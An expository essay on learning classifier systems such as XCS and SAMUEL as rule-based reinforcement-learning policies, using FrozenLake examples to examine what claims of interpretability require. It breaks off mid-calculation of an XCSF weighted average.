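# Learning classifier systems as explainable reinforcement-learning policies: what the interpretability claim does and does not establish

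## Reinforcement learning and systems that evolve rules

A learning classifier system (LCS) is a machine-learning method that evolves a set of IF-THEN rules and learns, from reward or from data, how good they are. The computer scientist John Holland introduced the idea in 1976 and built it around his better-known invention, the genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by imitating selection and inheritance. Researchers have since used LCSs for classification, data mining and clustering, but Holland meant them for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the finished ruleset is a policy, meaning that it determines what an agent does in every situation it can meet. The policies that have drawn the most attention in recent years are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell what such a network will do by reading its numerical weights.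 Advocates of LCSs argue that a set of IF-THEN rules is an explainable policy because people can read it.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one run of this process, from a starting state until the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time. The agent doesn't know in advance how its actions change the state or which of them lead to reward, so it has to learn this by trying them.

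A *policy* is the mapping from each state an agent can be in to the action it takes there. To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual one is the *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (counting from 0) and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, an agent that gets there on its tenth move earns $0.95^9$, about 0.63, while one that gets there on its twentieth earns about 0.38. Without discounting, both would earn 1, so the shorter route would have no advantage.

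The last piece of vocabulary is the *action-value function*, or Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on. $Q^*$ is the version for the best possible policy. Anyone who has $Q^*$ gets an optimal policy for free: in each state, take the action with the highest value. If one knows exactly how the environment works, a standard procedure called value iteration computes $Q^*$. A learning agent lacks that knowledge and has to estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known way of doing this, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, lands in state $s'$, and then nudges its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ toward

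$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The learner uses its current estimate of the next state's value in place of the future rewards it hasn't yet received. Early estimates are mostly wrong, but the learner observes the reward at the goal directly, and the value of that reward spreads backward to earlier states one step at a time.

The gaps between the values of good and bad actions can be small. When an agent is three moves from a goal, a move toward it is worth $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, a wasted move into a wall is worth 0.86, and a move directly away is worth 0.81. The agent has to estimate these values fairly precisely to rank the actions correctly.

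### FrozenLake

The running example is FrozenLake, a small grid game that researchers use as a test environment. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page, part of the documentation for a library of such environments, gives this map for the 8-by-8 version:

```
SFFFFFFF
FFFFFFFF
FFFHFFFF
FFFFFHFF
FFFHFFFF
FHHFFFHF
FHFFHFHF
FFFHFFFG
```

S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal. The agent can move left, down, right or up. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The episode ends when the agent falls into a hole or reaches the goal.

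The state is just the agent's position. Bishop and Gallagher (2020), in *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a pair $(x, y)$, column then row, with $(0,0)$ in the top left corner. They set a slip probability, which is the chance that the ice carries the agent sideways. At 0.1, the agent moves as intended 90% of the time and slides to each side 5% of the time. In the game's default setting, only one move in three goes as intended. An agent that bumps into the edge of the grid stays where it is, but the step still counts.

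Slipping changes which actions are best. Cell $(5,6)$ has a hole on either side, and without slipping, moving down from it is part of a shortest path to the goal. With a slip probability of 0.1, the same move has a 10% chance of ending the episode with no reward. At this discount factor, that risk reduces the expected return about as much as two extra moves would. Bishop and Gallagher ran value iteration on both versions of the 8 grid and found that several cells have more than one best action without slipping, because many paths tie for shortest, while every cell has exactly one with slipping.

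Many of the results discussed later come from *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2022), which uses grids with sides of 4, 8 and 12. The agent acts from the frozen cells, of which these grids have 11, 53 and 114 respectively. Each grid is used with slip probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, giving twelve environments, all with a discount factor of 0.95. The agent can start from any frozen cell, so the paper defines a policy's performance as its average return over all of them. The grids are small enough for value iteration to find the best achievable performance, so any learned policy's performance can be expressed as a fraction of it.

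The grids are also small enough for a policy to be written as a table. For the 8 grid, the table would have 53 lines, each giving one cell and one direction. Rules are meant to cover the same cells in fewer lines.

### What a rule looks like

A rule is a condition on the state plus an action, usually with learned numbers attached. (The LCS literature also calls it a classifier, hence the name of the field.) In FrozenLake the condition is typically a pair of intervals, one for each coordinate. Here is a made-up example for the 8 grid:

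> IF 0 ≤ x ≤ 6 AND 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 THEN Right

In plain English, this rule is "in the top two rows, except in the last column, go right". The condition describes a rectangle, and the rule *matches* a state when the state lies inside it. This one matches 14 of the 53 cells. If the ice isn't slippery, this rule and a second one, IF x = 7 AND 0 ≤ y ≤ 6 THEN Down, together take the agent to the goal by a shortest path from 21 cells.

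That works because the top two rows and the last column contain no holes. Elsewhere, widening a rectangle soon adds a cell that needs a different action or has a very different value. Bishop and Gallagher note that a few rules are enough for open ice, while the areas around holes need many more.

An LCS has to discover the rectangles and actions that make up its rules, and select which rules to keep. The two main kinds of LCS differ in what the genetic algorithm evolves. A *Michigan system* evolves single rules, and its whole population together is the solution. A *Pittsburgh system* evolves whole rulesets, each of which is a complete candidate policy.

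### XCS: a population of single rules

The best-known Michigan system is XCS, which Stewart Wilson published in 1995. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes its learning cycle, which goes roughly as follows.

When the agent is in a given state, XCS collects every rule whose condition matches that state. If no rule matches, it creates one that does. The matching rules often propose different actions. Each rule predicts the payoff its action will bring, and XCS takes a weighted average of these predictions to get one estimate per action. During training, it then takes either the action with the highest estimate or a random one, usually with equal probability. The matching rules that propose the chosen action form the *action set*, and these are the rules XCS updates based on what happens next.

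Call the payoff that the action turned out to bring $P$. When the episode continues, $P$ is the Q-learning target from above: the immediate reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Each rule in the action set keeps a prediction $p$ and a running estimate of its own error $\varepsilon$, and XCS adjusts both:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta(|P - p| - \varepsilon)$$

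$$p \leftarrow p + \beta(P - p)$$

The learning rate $\beta$ is often 0.1. So if a rule predicts a payoff of 0.70 and the actual payoff is 0.90, its prediction rises to 0.72.

Next, XCS turns the error $\varepsilon$ into an accuracy $\kappa$. A rule whose error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ gets an accuracy of 1. Any other rule gets $\alpha(\varepsilon_0/\varepsilon)^\nu$, which falls steeply as the error grows. With Bishop and Gallagher's settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, $\nu = 5$), a rule whose error is 0.02, twice the tolerance, has an accuracy of about 0.003. XCS then divides each rule's accuracy by the total for the action set, and the rule's *fitness* moves toward that share.

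XCS stood out because it bases a rule's fitness on how accurately the rule predicts payoff, regardless of the payoff's size. A rule that sends the agent into a hole and correctly predicts a payoff of 0 is as fit as one that leads to the goal and correctly predicts 0.9. XCS therefore keeps rules about bad moves as well as good ones, and is meant to build a complete map of what every action is worth in every state. This map contains much more than a policy strictly needs, which affects how large the rulesets get.

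The genetic algorithm runs periodically inside an action set. It picks two parents, favouring the fitter rules, recombines their conditions, makes a few random changes and adds the offspring to the population. Once the population is full, XCS makes room by deleting rules chosen from the whole population. Wilson saw that this should favour general rules. Suppose two rules are equally accurate and one covers everything the other does and more. The broader rule will appear in more action sets, so it will have more chances to reproduce and should eventually displace the narrower one. Bull reports that Martin Butz and colleagues later expressed this as an equation that predicted how specific the rules would become in several simple scenarios. In principle, rules stop becoming more general when further generality would make them less accurate.

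In FrozenLake, XCS would treat the earlier "go right" rule as inaccurate even though its advice is good. On firm ice, going right is worth about 0.51 in the top left corner and about 0.74 in the cell nearest the goal, so any single predicted number will be off by 0.11 or more somewhere in the rectangle, which is over ten times the tolerance. In Wilson's later version, XCSF, each rule computes its prediction from the state, usually as a weighted sum of the coordinates. Such a prediction can match the values in that rectangle to within about 0.005, so XCSF can keep the wide rule. Bishop and Gallagher's experiments and the XCS runs by Bishop and colleagues both use predictions of this kind.

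Even so, the small gaps between actions can lead XCSF to choose a suboptimal one. Bishop and Gallagher trained it thirty times on the 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.1. At $(6,0)$ the only optimal action is Down, but 25 of the 30 trained systems chose Right. Bishop and Gallagher call this choice sensible, though not optimal, which seems fair because Right also brings the agent closer to the goal.

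### SAMUEL: a population of whole rulesets

The classic Pittsburgh system for reinforcement learning is SAMUEL. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990) tests it on a simulated plane trying to dodge a missile. Six sensors measure quantities such as the missile's distance and speed, and the plane chooses among nine turning rates. The reward is 1,000 for an escape and between 10 and 200 for a hit, depending on how long the plane lasted. The sensors allow more than 25 million distinct readings, so a table with one line per state is not feasible.

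SAMUEL's rules also use intervals. In one sample rule, the plane turns 90 degrees if it is turning at 0 to 45 degrees, it detected the missile 4 to 14 seconds ago, and the missile is 500 to 1,400 units away, moving at a speed of 50 to 850 and pointing somewhere between 30 degrees to one side of the plane and 90 degrees to the other. The rule is long, but a person can follow it. Grefenstette and colleagues chose this kind of rule language partly because they expected it to make the learned knowledge easier to explain to human operators.

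In most of their experiments, the population is 100 rulesets ("plans", in their terms) of at most 32 rules each. To score a ruleset, SAMUEL uses it to fly the plane for 20 episodes and averages the payoffs. Rulesets that score well become parents. Crossover distributes whole rules from two parents between two offspring, and is designed to keep together rules that fired one after another in a successful escape. Mutation changes part of a rule, such as the bounds of an interval or the action.

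SAMUEL also does some learning at the level of single rules. For each rule, it keeps a running estimate of the mean and variance of the payoff in episodes where the rule was active. The rule's *strength* is the mean minus the standard deviation, so a rule that reliably leads to a decent result can be stronger than an erratic one with a higher average. SAMUEL uses these strengths to choose between conflicting rules. Bishop and colleagues point out that the method is crude in one respect, because every rule that was active in an episode gets credit for the same payoff, whether it fired at the start or at the end.

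Pittsburgh systems differ from XCS mainly in when they evaluate and what they score. XCS learns online, adjusting its payoff predictions as the agent moves, whereas a Pittsburgh system has to run complete episodes to score a whole ruleset. Bishop and colleagues built two new Pittsburgh systems as simpler relatives of SAMUEL. To score one ruleset on the slippery 8 grid, these systems run 30 episodes from each of the 53 frozen cells, or 1,590 in total. If the agent ever reaches a cell that no rule covers, the ruleset scores zero. However, a ruleset only has to produce good behaviour, so it can omit rules for moves the agent will never make and leave most of the payoff map uncovered.

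### From Holland's classifier systems to the present

Holland and Judith Reitman built the first working LCS, CS-1, in 1978. Its rules had conditions written as strings of 0, 1 and the wildcard #, so 1#1 matched both 101 and 111. It learned to navigate a seven-location maze. In Holland's 1980 redesign, rules passed credit back along a chain to the rules that had acted before them. CS-1 had rewarded rules for predicting payoff accurately, and the new design largely gave this up. Bull thinks this may have been the most important change, though it got less notice. The full system was complicated and hard to get working, and interest faded.

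The Pittsburgh approach dates from the same year, when Stephen Smith, at the University of Pittsburgh, described LS-1, a system that evolved whole rulesets. Much of SAMUEL's design comes from LS-1. The Michigan approach is named after the University of Michigan, where Holland worked.

Wilson revived Michigan systems with ZCS (1994), a "zeroth-level" system that dropped much of Holland's design and borrowed discounting from reinforcement learning. It performed well but not optimally. XCS followed a year later and went back to judging rules by their accuracy. Most later Michigan systems descend from XCS.

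The field is now usually called "evolutionary rule-based machine learning", and its long-running workshop has changed its name to match. *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*, by Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a wider family that includes LCSs and, for example, fuzzy rule systems and methods modelled on ant colonies. The survey covers 63 papers from about two years. One of these, by Pier Luca Lanzi and Daniele Loiacono, reduces XCS to three functions: setting up the system, returning the estimated value of each action in a given state, and updating the rules after the payoff is received. Described this way, XCS is a fairly ordinary method of learning a Q-function, except that it stores the function in a population of rules instead of the weights of a deep network.

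## The argument from readable rules to explainable policies

Papers on LCSs in reinforcement learning tend to argue for explainability in a sentence or two before turning to the algorithms. Bishop and colleagues call deep learning's solutions "inherently opaque" and write that LCSs, because they use symbolic IF-THEN rules, "are capable of producing human interpretable solutions". Büttner and von Mammen, in *Training a Reinforcement Learning Agent based on XCS*, trained a variant of XCS to play a two-player version of the video game Snake, and write that its rules can "easily be analysed, interpreted and even adapted by humans". Schönberner and colleagues write that evolved rules regularly serve in safety-critical systems, "garnering stakeholder trust and enabling enhanced verification". Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*,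 want LCSs to advise factory operators on machine settings. Their system would learn from recorded examples instead of trial and error, but they make much the same claim, that LCSs are "regarded as excellent for interpretability".

Spelled out, the argument behind these remarks seems to have five premises:

1. People can't read a policy stored in a deep network.
2. An LCS policy is a set of IF-THEN rules.
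3. People can read such rules.
4. The rules are the policy itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misreport it.
5. An LCS can keep the ruleset small without losing much return.

The conclusion is that people can understand the policy.

The claim that nobody can read a network policy is probably the safest of these for large tasks, but it hardly matters on FrozenLake. Anyone with a trained network can run it once for each of the 53 frozen cells in the 8×8 grid and draw the chosen directions as arrows on the map. The drawing would record the policy exactly, and most people would probably find it easier to use than a list of rectangles. Small grids are good for testing algorithms, but they can't be used to show that anyone needs rules.

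The need arises in tasks with too many states to list, such as SAMUEL's missile-dodging problem. Rules also get harder to read in these tasks, which weakens the argument. Bishop and colleagues concede that a rule built from intervals needs one interval for every state variable, so with many variables the individual rules may be hard to interpret even if there are few rules.

The second premise is true by definition, but the definition is loose. The survey by Schönberner and colleagues includes systems in which a neural network decides whether a rule matches, and one in which a large language model decides this for rules written in ordinary language. These rules all have an IF part and a THEN part, but a reader can't be certain from the rule alone when it will apply. So the claim that people can read rules has to be about particular kinds of rule, and interval rules are the most promising.

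### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers often call a model interpretable without saying what that means. Lipton argues that the word covers several separate ideas and that anyone claiming interpretability should define the term first. The paper deals with supervised learning and sets reinforcement learning aside, but its three senses of transparency carry over to policies fairly well.

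*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters to the output in reasonable time. The two example rules for FrozenLake amount to "go right in the top two rows" and "go down in the last column", so someone told that the agent is at (3,1) can answer "right" almost at once.

Lipton notes that simulatability may depend either on a model's total size or on how much of it a person has to work through for one input. The two can be very different. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints takes only ten yes/no questions to get through. In most rulesets, any rule might match, so a person has to check them all, unless the rules form an ordered list in which the first matching rule applies.

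*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Interval rules do well on this criterion if their inputs are meaningful. The Snake agent's state consists of 14 yes/no values, such as whether there is an apple directly ahead, so anyone who knows the game can understand a rule about them. Schönberner and colleagues describe a system that compresses images with a neural network and then learns rules over the compressed values. A condition like "the fourth value is between 0.2 and 0.7" would be short and exact, but it would mean nothing to a reader. The learned numbers in XCS are also a problem, because a rule's fitness depends on how accurate its competitors are and can't be interpreted by looking at that rule alone.

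*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, is about training. The standard example is a linear model, whose training provably reaches a unique solution. LCSs have little of this transparency, because the genetic algorithm makes random changes and different runs can produce different policies, as XCSF's did on the slippery 8 grid. Deep networks lack it as well, so this criterion doesn't favour either method.

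Some later papers use the same term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it to mean that people can understand the procedure by which a model gets from input to output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines it similarly. LCSs easily meet this definition. Arguably, so does a network with published weights, since every step is ordinary arithmetic.

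*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the three senses as levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A decomposable model is simulatable only if it is also self-contained enough for a person to think about it as a whole. For LCSs, most of the difficulty lies in meeting this extra condition. Readable interval rules are good grounds for calling a policy decomposable, but to conclude that people can understand the policy, we need to show that it is at least simulatable.

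### Faithful, verifiable and trustworthy

Advocates also mention trust and verification, which are distinct from interpretability. An explanation is *faithful* if it agrees with what the model computes. A policy is *verifiable* to the extent that someone can establish that it has a given property, such as never walking into a hole. It is *trustworthy* if it will do well at what people really want from it, including in conditions that differ from training.

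Suppose someone widens the "go right" rule by one row:

> IF 0 ≤ x ≤ 6 AND 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 THEN Right

The new rule is as easy to read as the old one, and if the agent runs on it, it is a perfectly faithful account of what the agent does. But there is a hole at (3,2), and the agent will walk into it from any of the three cells to its left. A reader who has the map can see this and should trust the policy less. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes among its basic principles that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

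Lipton also argues that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, measuring its performance should be enough, and interpretability is unnecessary. People ask for interpretability when they suspect that the score leaves something out. On FrozenLake the score leaves out very little, because the reward covers everything anyone wants from the agent. But when someone uses an LCS to set machine parameters in a factory, a setting can score well on the recorded data and still be a bad idea.

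Verification doesn't require a human reader. A program can check the widened rule against every cell and report the hole, and on a grid this small it could check a network the same way. Interval conditions have an advantage in larger state spaces because, as long as the rules don't conflict, a program can compare a whole rectangle with the position of a hole instead of visiting every state inside it. This benefit comes from the form of the rules, so it would remain even if there were too many for a person to read.

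### Rudin's case against separate explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best defence of the idea that the rules are the policy. Rudin criticizes the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and presenting the imitation as an explanation. If the imitation always agreed with the black box, it could replace it. So if anyone still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

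In reinforcement learning these errors compound, because predicting where the agent will go requires predicting a series of actions. If an explanation is right about 90% of cells and its errors fall at random, the chance that it is right about every cell on a ten-cell path is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

Even an imitation that gets every output right can mislead readers about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The fitted model could match the scores fairly closely while using different information from COMPAS.

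Lipton describes a similar risk in reinforcement learning. Samantha Krening and colleagues built a system in which one model picks actions and another explains the strategy in words. They trained the second model to produce explanations like those human players had given. Its output can therefore sound plausible whether or not it describes the reasons for the agent's choices.

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read in the first place. One example is a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on defendants in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Anyone can apply the list in a few seconds,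 and what they read is the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

An LCS policy can have the same property, provided the reader sees everything that affects the agent's choice. Rules often overlap and prescribe different actions, and in XCS the learned numbers then determine which action is chosen. A printout of only the conditions and actions is therefore incomplete, and would be the kind of simplified imitation of the policy that Rudin objects to.

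The ruleset that people read must also be the one that chooses the actions. Many researchers shorten a ruleset after training, a step called compaction. Heider and colleagues correctly want the compacted model both to make the recommendations and to supply the explanations. If an engineer kept the full ruleset in control but showed operators the compacted one, the rules they read could be wrong about what the system will do.

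### When a faithful policy is too large to follow

Faithfulness alone doesn't make a policy explainable. The weights of a deep network are also the policy itself, so a printout of them would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would call it an explanation. The CORELS list is useful because it is both faithful and short, and Rudin's argument doesn't guarantee that a faithful model will be short.

Lipton applies this point to rules in particular, arguing that because people can only take in so much, no family of models is interpretable by nature, and an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. For example, a network with the two FrozenLake coordinates as inputs, three hidden units and one output for each of the four directions has 25 parameters. So small a network may not be able to learn the task, but a person with a calculator could work out its chosen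 action in a few minutes. A ruleset with 500 interval rules has 2,000 bounds to check. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* also warns that a very large number of simple rules would prevent a person from working out the decision just by thinking.

As an objection about simulatability, this seems right to me only in the sense Lipton gives the word; it has less force against decomposability.

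Someone who works out the action with a calculator gets the right action but learns nothing about the pattern behind it. Someone who reads one of the 500 rules at least learns what that rule does in one part of the grid.

The advocates accept that the size and form of a rule set affect how readable it is. Heider and colleagues say that how well people can follow an LCS is limited mainly by the number of rules and how they are formulated. They expect rules to be harder to follow when the conditions use non-linear functions or the conclusions come from a neural network. Schönberner and colleagues write that large rule populations remain a problem for the field and that these systems could still be made more transparent.

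Büttner and von Mammen admit that they haven't yet made full use of being able to inspect their agent's rules. Their best configurations allowed a rule population of up to 2,000. During their work, the agent started moving in circles, which was a decent strategy because its opponents tended to crash first. They responded by reducing the penalty for losing from 100 to 10, and they don't report consulting the rules to find out what had gone wrong. This shows that people can have a rule-based policy and still study it through its behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the rules were unreadable.

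Rudin partly answers the problem of size by arguing that individual decisions by a very large model can still have short explanations. A bank's model might contain hundreds of rules, each of which is a sufficient reason to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only one rule that applies, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", because the rest of the model makes no difference to that case.

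This works because all of the bank's rules lead to the same outcome. In a policy, one matching rule may recommend Right while another recommends Down, so a reader who sees only one of these rules can't tell what the agent will do. An ordered list avoids the conflict, but the reader also has to know that no earlier rule matched. A good explanation of one move only helps the reader understand why the agent made that move. Someone who wants to know what it will do elsewhere still has to read the whole ruleset.

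### How small is small enough?

The claim that an LCS can keep its rulesets small is meant to deal with all this, but it needs a standard for what counts as small. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. It isn't obvious what counts as one item in a ruleset. A FrozenLake rule has four bounds and an action, yet a reader who knows the grid can take in "top two rows, go right" as one item. The sample rule from SAMUEL has five conditions on quantities such as speed and distance, and most people would need to read it more than once.

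Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these items "cognitive chunks" and suggest that their form and organisation matter as well as their number. They also expect the answer to depend on the reader. A person at a hospital bedside has much less time than a scientist, and an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms familiar facts. Heider and colleagues take the same view of LCSs. They list seven questions to ask the people who will use or oversee a system, including how many rules are too many, and doubt that one answer will fit most applications.

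The other half of the claim is that small rulesets don't lose much return. Rudin has long argued for a similar view, that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. But Rudin and colleagues distinguish interpretability from sparsity, which is roughly what LCS researchers mean by a small ruleset. They say there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models.

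They do offer a reason for optimism, which is that many problems have a large number of models that perform almost as well as the best one. If this group is large enough, then under weak assumptions it must contain a simple model. FrozenLake illustrates how this might apply to policies. On non-slippery ice, several cells have more than one best action, and a ruleset can use whichever one lets its rules cover wider rectangles. Slippery ice removes these ties, so a ruleset that isn't quite compact enough can only save rules by giving up some return.

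A given task may not have a good small policy. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, define a problem's complexity as that of the simplest model that can solve it to the desired standard. If that model is too complex to follow, no learning method can produce a readable one that meets the standard. Rudin and colleagues list when an interpretable policy can match a black box as an open question, and would like a simple test for this that people could run before looking for such a policy.

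However, a large LCS ruleset may reflect the search method more than the complexity of the task. Rudin points out that methods which build rules by trial and improvement may use 200 conditions where five would do, and LCSs search in a similarly rough way.

### From printed rules to understanding

The weakest point in the argument is the move from "this policy can be printed as rules" to "people can understand this policy". "Interpretable" can describe either one, so the move is easy to miss. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations that people understand, but it is hard to understand as a whole because there are so many of them and they interact. The same can be true of rules. Zhou and colleagues therefore can't be right, taken literally, when they write that building solutions from interpretable components "can ensure the interpretability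 of the resulting models". They evidently know this, since elsewhere in the paper they describe interpretability as a spectrum and say that models become harder to follow as they grow.

Bishop and colleagues make a more modest version of this argument when they describe one system's rulesets as "more parsimonious and therefore more interpretable" than those of XCS. The comparison is plausible. If two rulesets use the same kind of rule and solve the same task, the one with far fewer rules is probably easier to follow. But a ruleset can be more interpretable than another and still be too large for anyone to understand.

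A smaller model is also not always easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues mention models of loan decisions that aren't sparse but are still interpretable because they are visualised well. They add that people might reject a sparser model because it ignores much of an applicant's credit history. Similarly, the arrow map of FrozenLake has 53 arrows, more parts than a set of 20 overlapping rectangles, but a person can read the agent's next move from the map without working out which rectangles apply.

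Understanding a policy may also take more than simulating it. Someone who can work out the agent's action in any cell might still not see that two rules together send it back and forth between two cells. Showing that people can apply readable rules one step at a time therefore doesn't establish that the rules help them understand behaviour over many steps.

### The evidence each premise needs

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three kinds. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether the explanations help them do it better. A *human-grounded* evaluation also involves people, but the task is simpler and the participants needn't be experts. They might predict a model's output from its input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. A *functionally-grounded*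 evaluation involves no people, and researchers measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules.

Proxies are cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once someone has already tested on people that the proxy tracks what it is supposed to. Their main recommendation is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". Applied to the argument for LCSs, this gives something like the following:

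| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People can't read a network policy | Tests in which people try to predict a network's actions, with good explanation tools, on a task with too many states to list |
| An LCS policy is a set of IF-THEN rules | A full printout, including every learned number that affects the choice of action |
| People can read such rules | Experiments in which people use rulesets of different sizes and kinds |
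| The rules are the policy | A check that the printed ruleset and the running agent choose the same actions |
| An LCS can keep the ruleset small without losing much return | The size and return of the same rulesets, alongside the best achievable return |

A computer can do most of the work of printing the rules, checking the printout against the running agent, and comparing size with return. Testing the two claims about what people can read requires human participants, and a rule count cannot replace them until someone has shown how it relates to what people can do.

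*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. The study measured it by giving people mathematical formulas with multiple-choice questions about their output and counting the correct answers. To measure decomposability, it asked how a formula behaves when one of its variables varies within an interval.

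This would be easy to adapt to LCSs. Participants could see a ruleset and a cell, predict which way the agent will move, and then say which change of position would make it move differently. The experiment would have to include rulesets as large as those LCSs produce, and it should give some participants a decision tree or an arrow map for comparison.

The best test of whether people can understand the policy well enough to rely on it would be one run in the setting where they will use it. In the factory that Heider and colleagues have in mind, for example, the test could ask operators, only some of whom could see the rules, to decide whether to accept the system's recommended settings. If the rules help, the operators who see them should reject more of the bad recommendations.

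## How a ruleset chooses an action

In most LCS policies, several rules match at once, and the system needs a procedure for choosing one action from those the rules specify. How much a reader can learn from a single rule depends mainly on that procedure. For example, the rule "in the top two rows, except in the last column, go right" covers 14 cells of FrozenLake, but a reader can use it alone to predict what the agent does in those cells only if no other rule matches them and specifies a different action.

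### A general formula

Schönberner and colleagues give a formula that covers most systems of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, the output for an input $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(x)\,\gamma_k\,\hat f_k(x)$$

Here $K$ is the number of rules, and $m_k(x)$ is 1 if rule $k$ matches $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The rule's output, such as its payoff prediction, is $\hat f_k(x)$, and its *mixing weight* $\gamma_k$ determines how much that output counts. Systems usually scale the matching rules' weights so they add up to 1. When the rules predict payoffs, the system can apply the formula to each action separately, using only the rules that propose that action, and take the action with the highest result.

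A printed rule normally shows its condition, which determines $m_k$, and its action, but not $\hat f_k$ or $\gamma_k$. Scaling also makes a rule's weight depend on which other rules match, so the same rule can have all the weight in one state and a tenth of it in another.

The same list of conditions and actions can also produce different policies, depending on the procedure used to choose an action. Schönberner and colleagues describe a system called EVOTER that can execute the first matching rule, the rule with the highest coefficient on its action, or the actions of all matching rules, either in sequence or in parallel.

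### Ordered lists

The simplest procedure is to put the rules in order and use the first one that matches. PPL-DL (DL stands for "decision list"), one of the two Pittsburgh systems that Bishop and colleagues built, works this way. In the formula, the first matching rule gets a weight of 1 and every other rule gets 0. The rules have no predictions or fitness values, so the printed list is the complete policy.

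Here is a made-up list for the 8 grid without slipping:

> 1. IF x = 7 THEN Down
> 2. IF 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 THEN Right

These two rules handle the same 21 cells as the earlier pair, but the second is shorter because it no longer has to exclude the last column, which the first rule handles. Someone who reads only the second rule will be wrong about cells (7,0) and (7,1). If the rules swap places, with no change to either one, an agent in the top right corner will push against the edge of the grid until the episode runs out of time.

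*RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a tool for explaining classifiers through rules, notes that each rule in such a list fires only if no earlier rule applies. PPL-DL's lists for the 8 grid have 21 rules, so to know when the last one fires, a reader has to check that none of the other 20 applies.

Working out why a ruleset gave a particular output can become too hard to do by hand when there are many input variables. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) define an explanation of an output as a set of input features whose values guarantee that output, whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev had already shown that finding such a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard for a decision list, so no known method is fast in every case. Siala and colleagues therefore leave decision lists out of their study.

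The result matters little for small problems, because a computer could go through all 16,384 combinations of the Snake agent's 14 yes/no inputs almost instantly. But the result does suggest that a long list is less transparent than it looks. A reader can easily work out the action in a given state by reading from the top and stopping at the first rule that matches, but still doesn't know which facts about the situation were responsible.

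### XCSF: a weighted average

XCSF estimates the value of each action by averaging the predictions of the rules in its action set, with fitness as the weight:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_k F_k\,p_k(s)}{\sum_k F_k}$$

Here $p_k(s)$ is what rule $k$ predicts in state $s$, $F_k$ is its fitness, and both sums run over the rules that match $s$ and propose $a$. When the agent isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose four rules match the agent's current cell. The numbers are illustrative:

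| Rule | Action | Predicted payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Up | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Right | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Right | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The two estimates are

$$\hat Q(\text{Up}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.40}{0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.46$$

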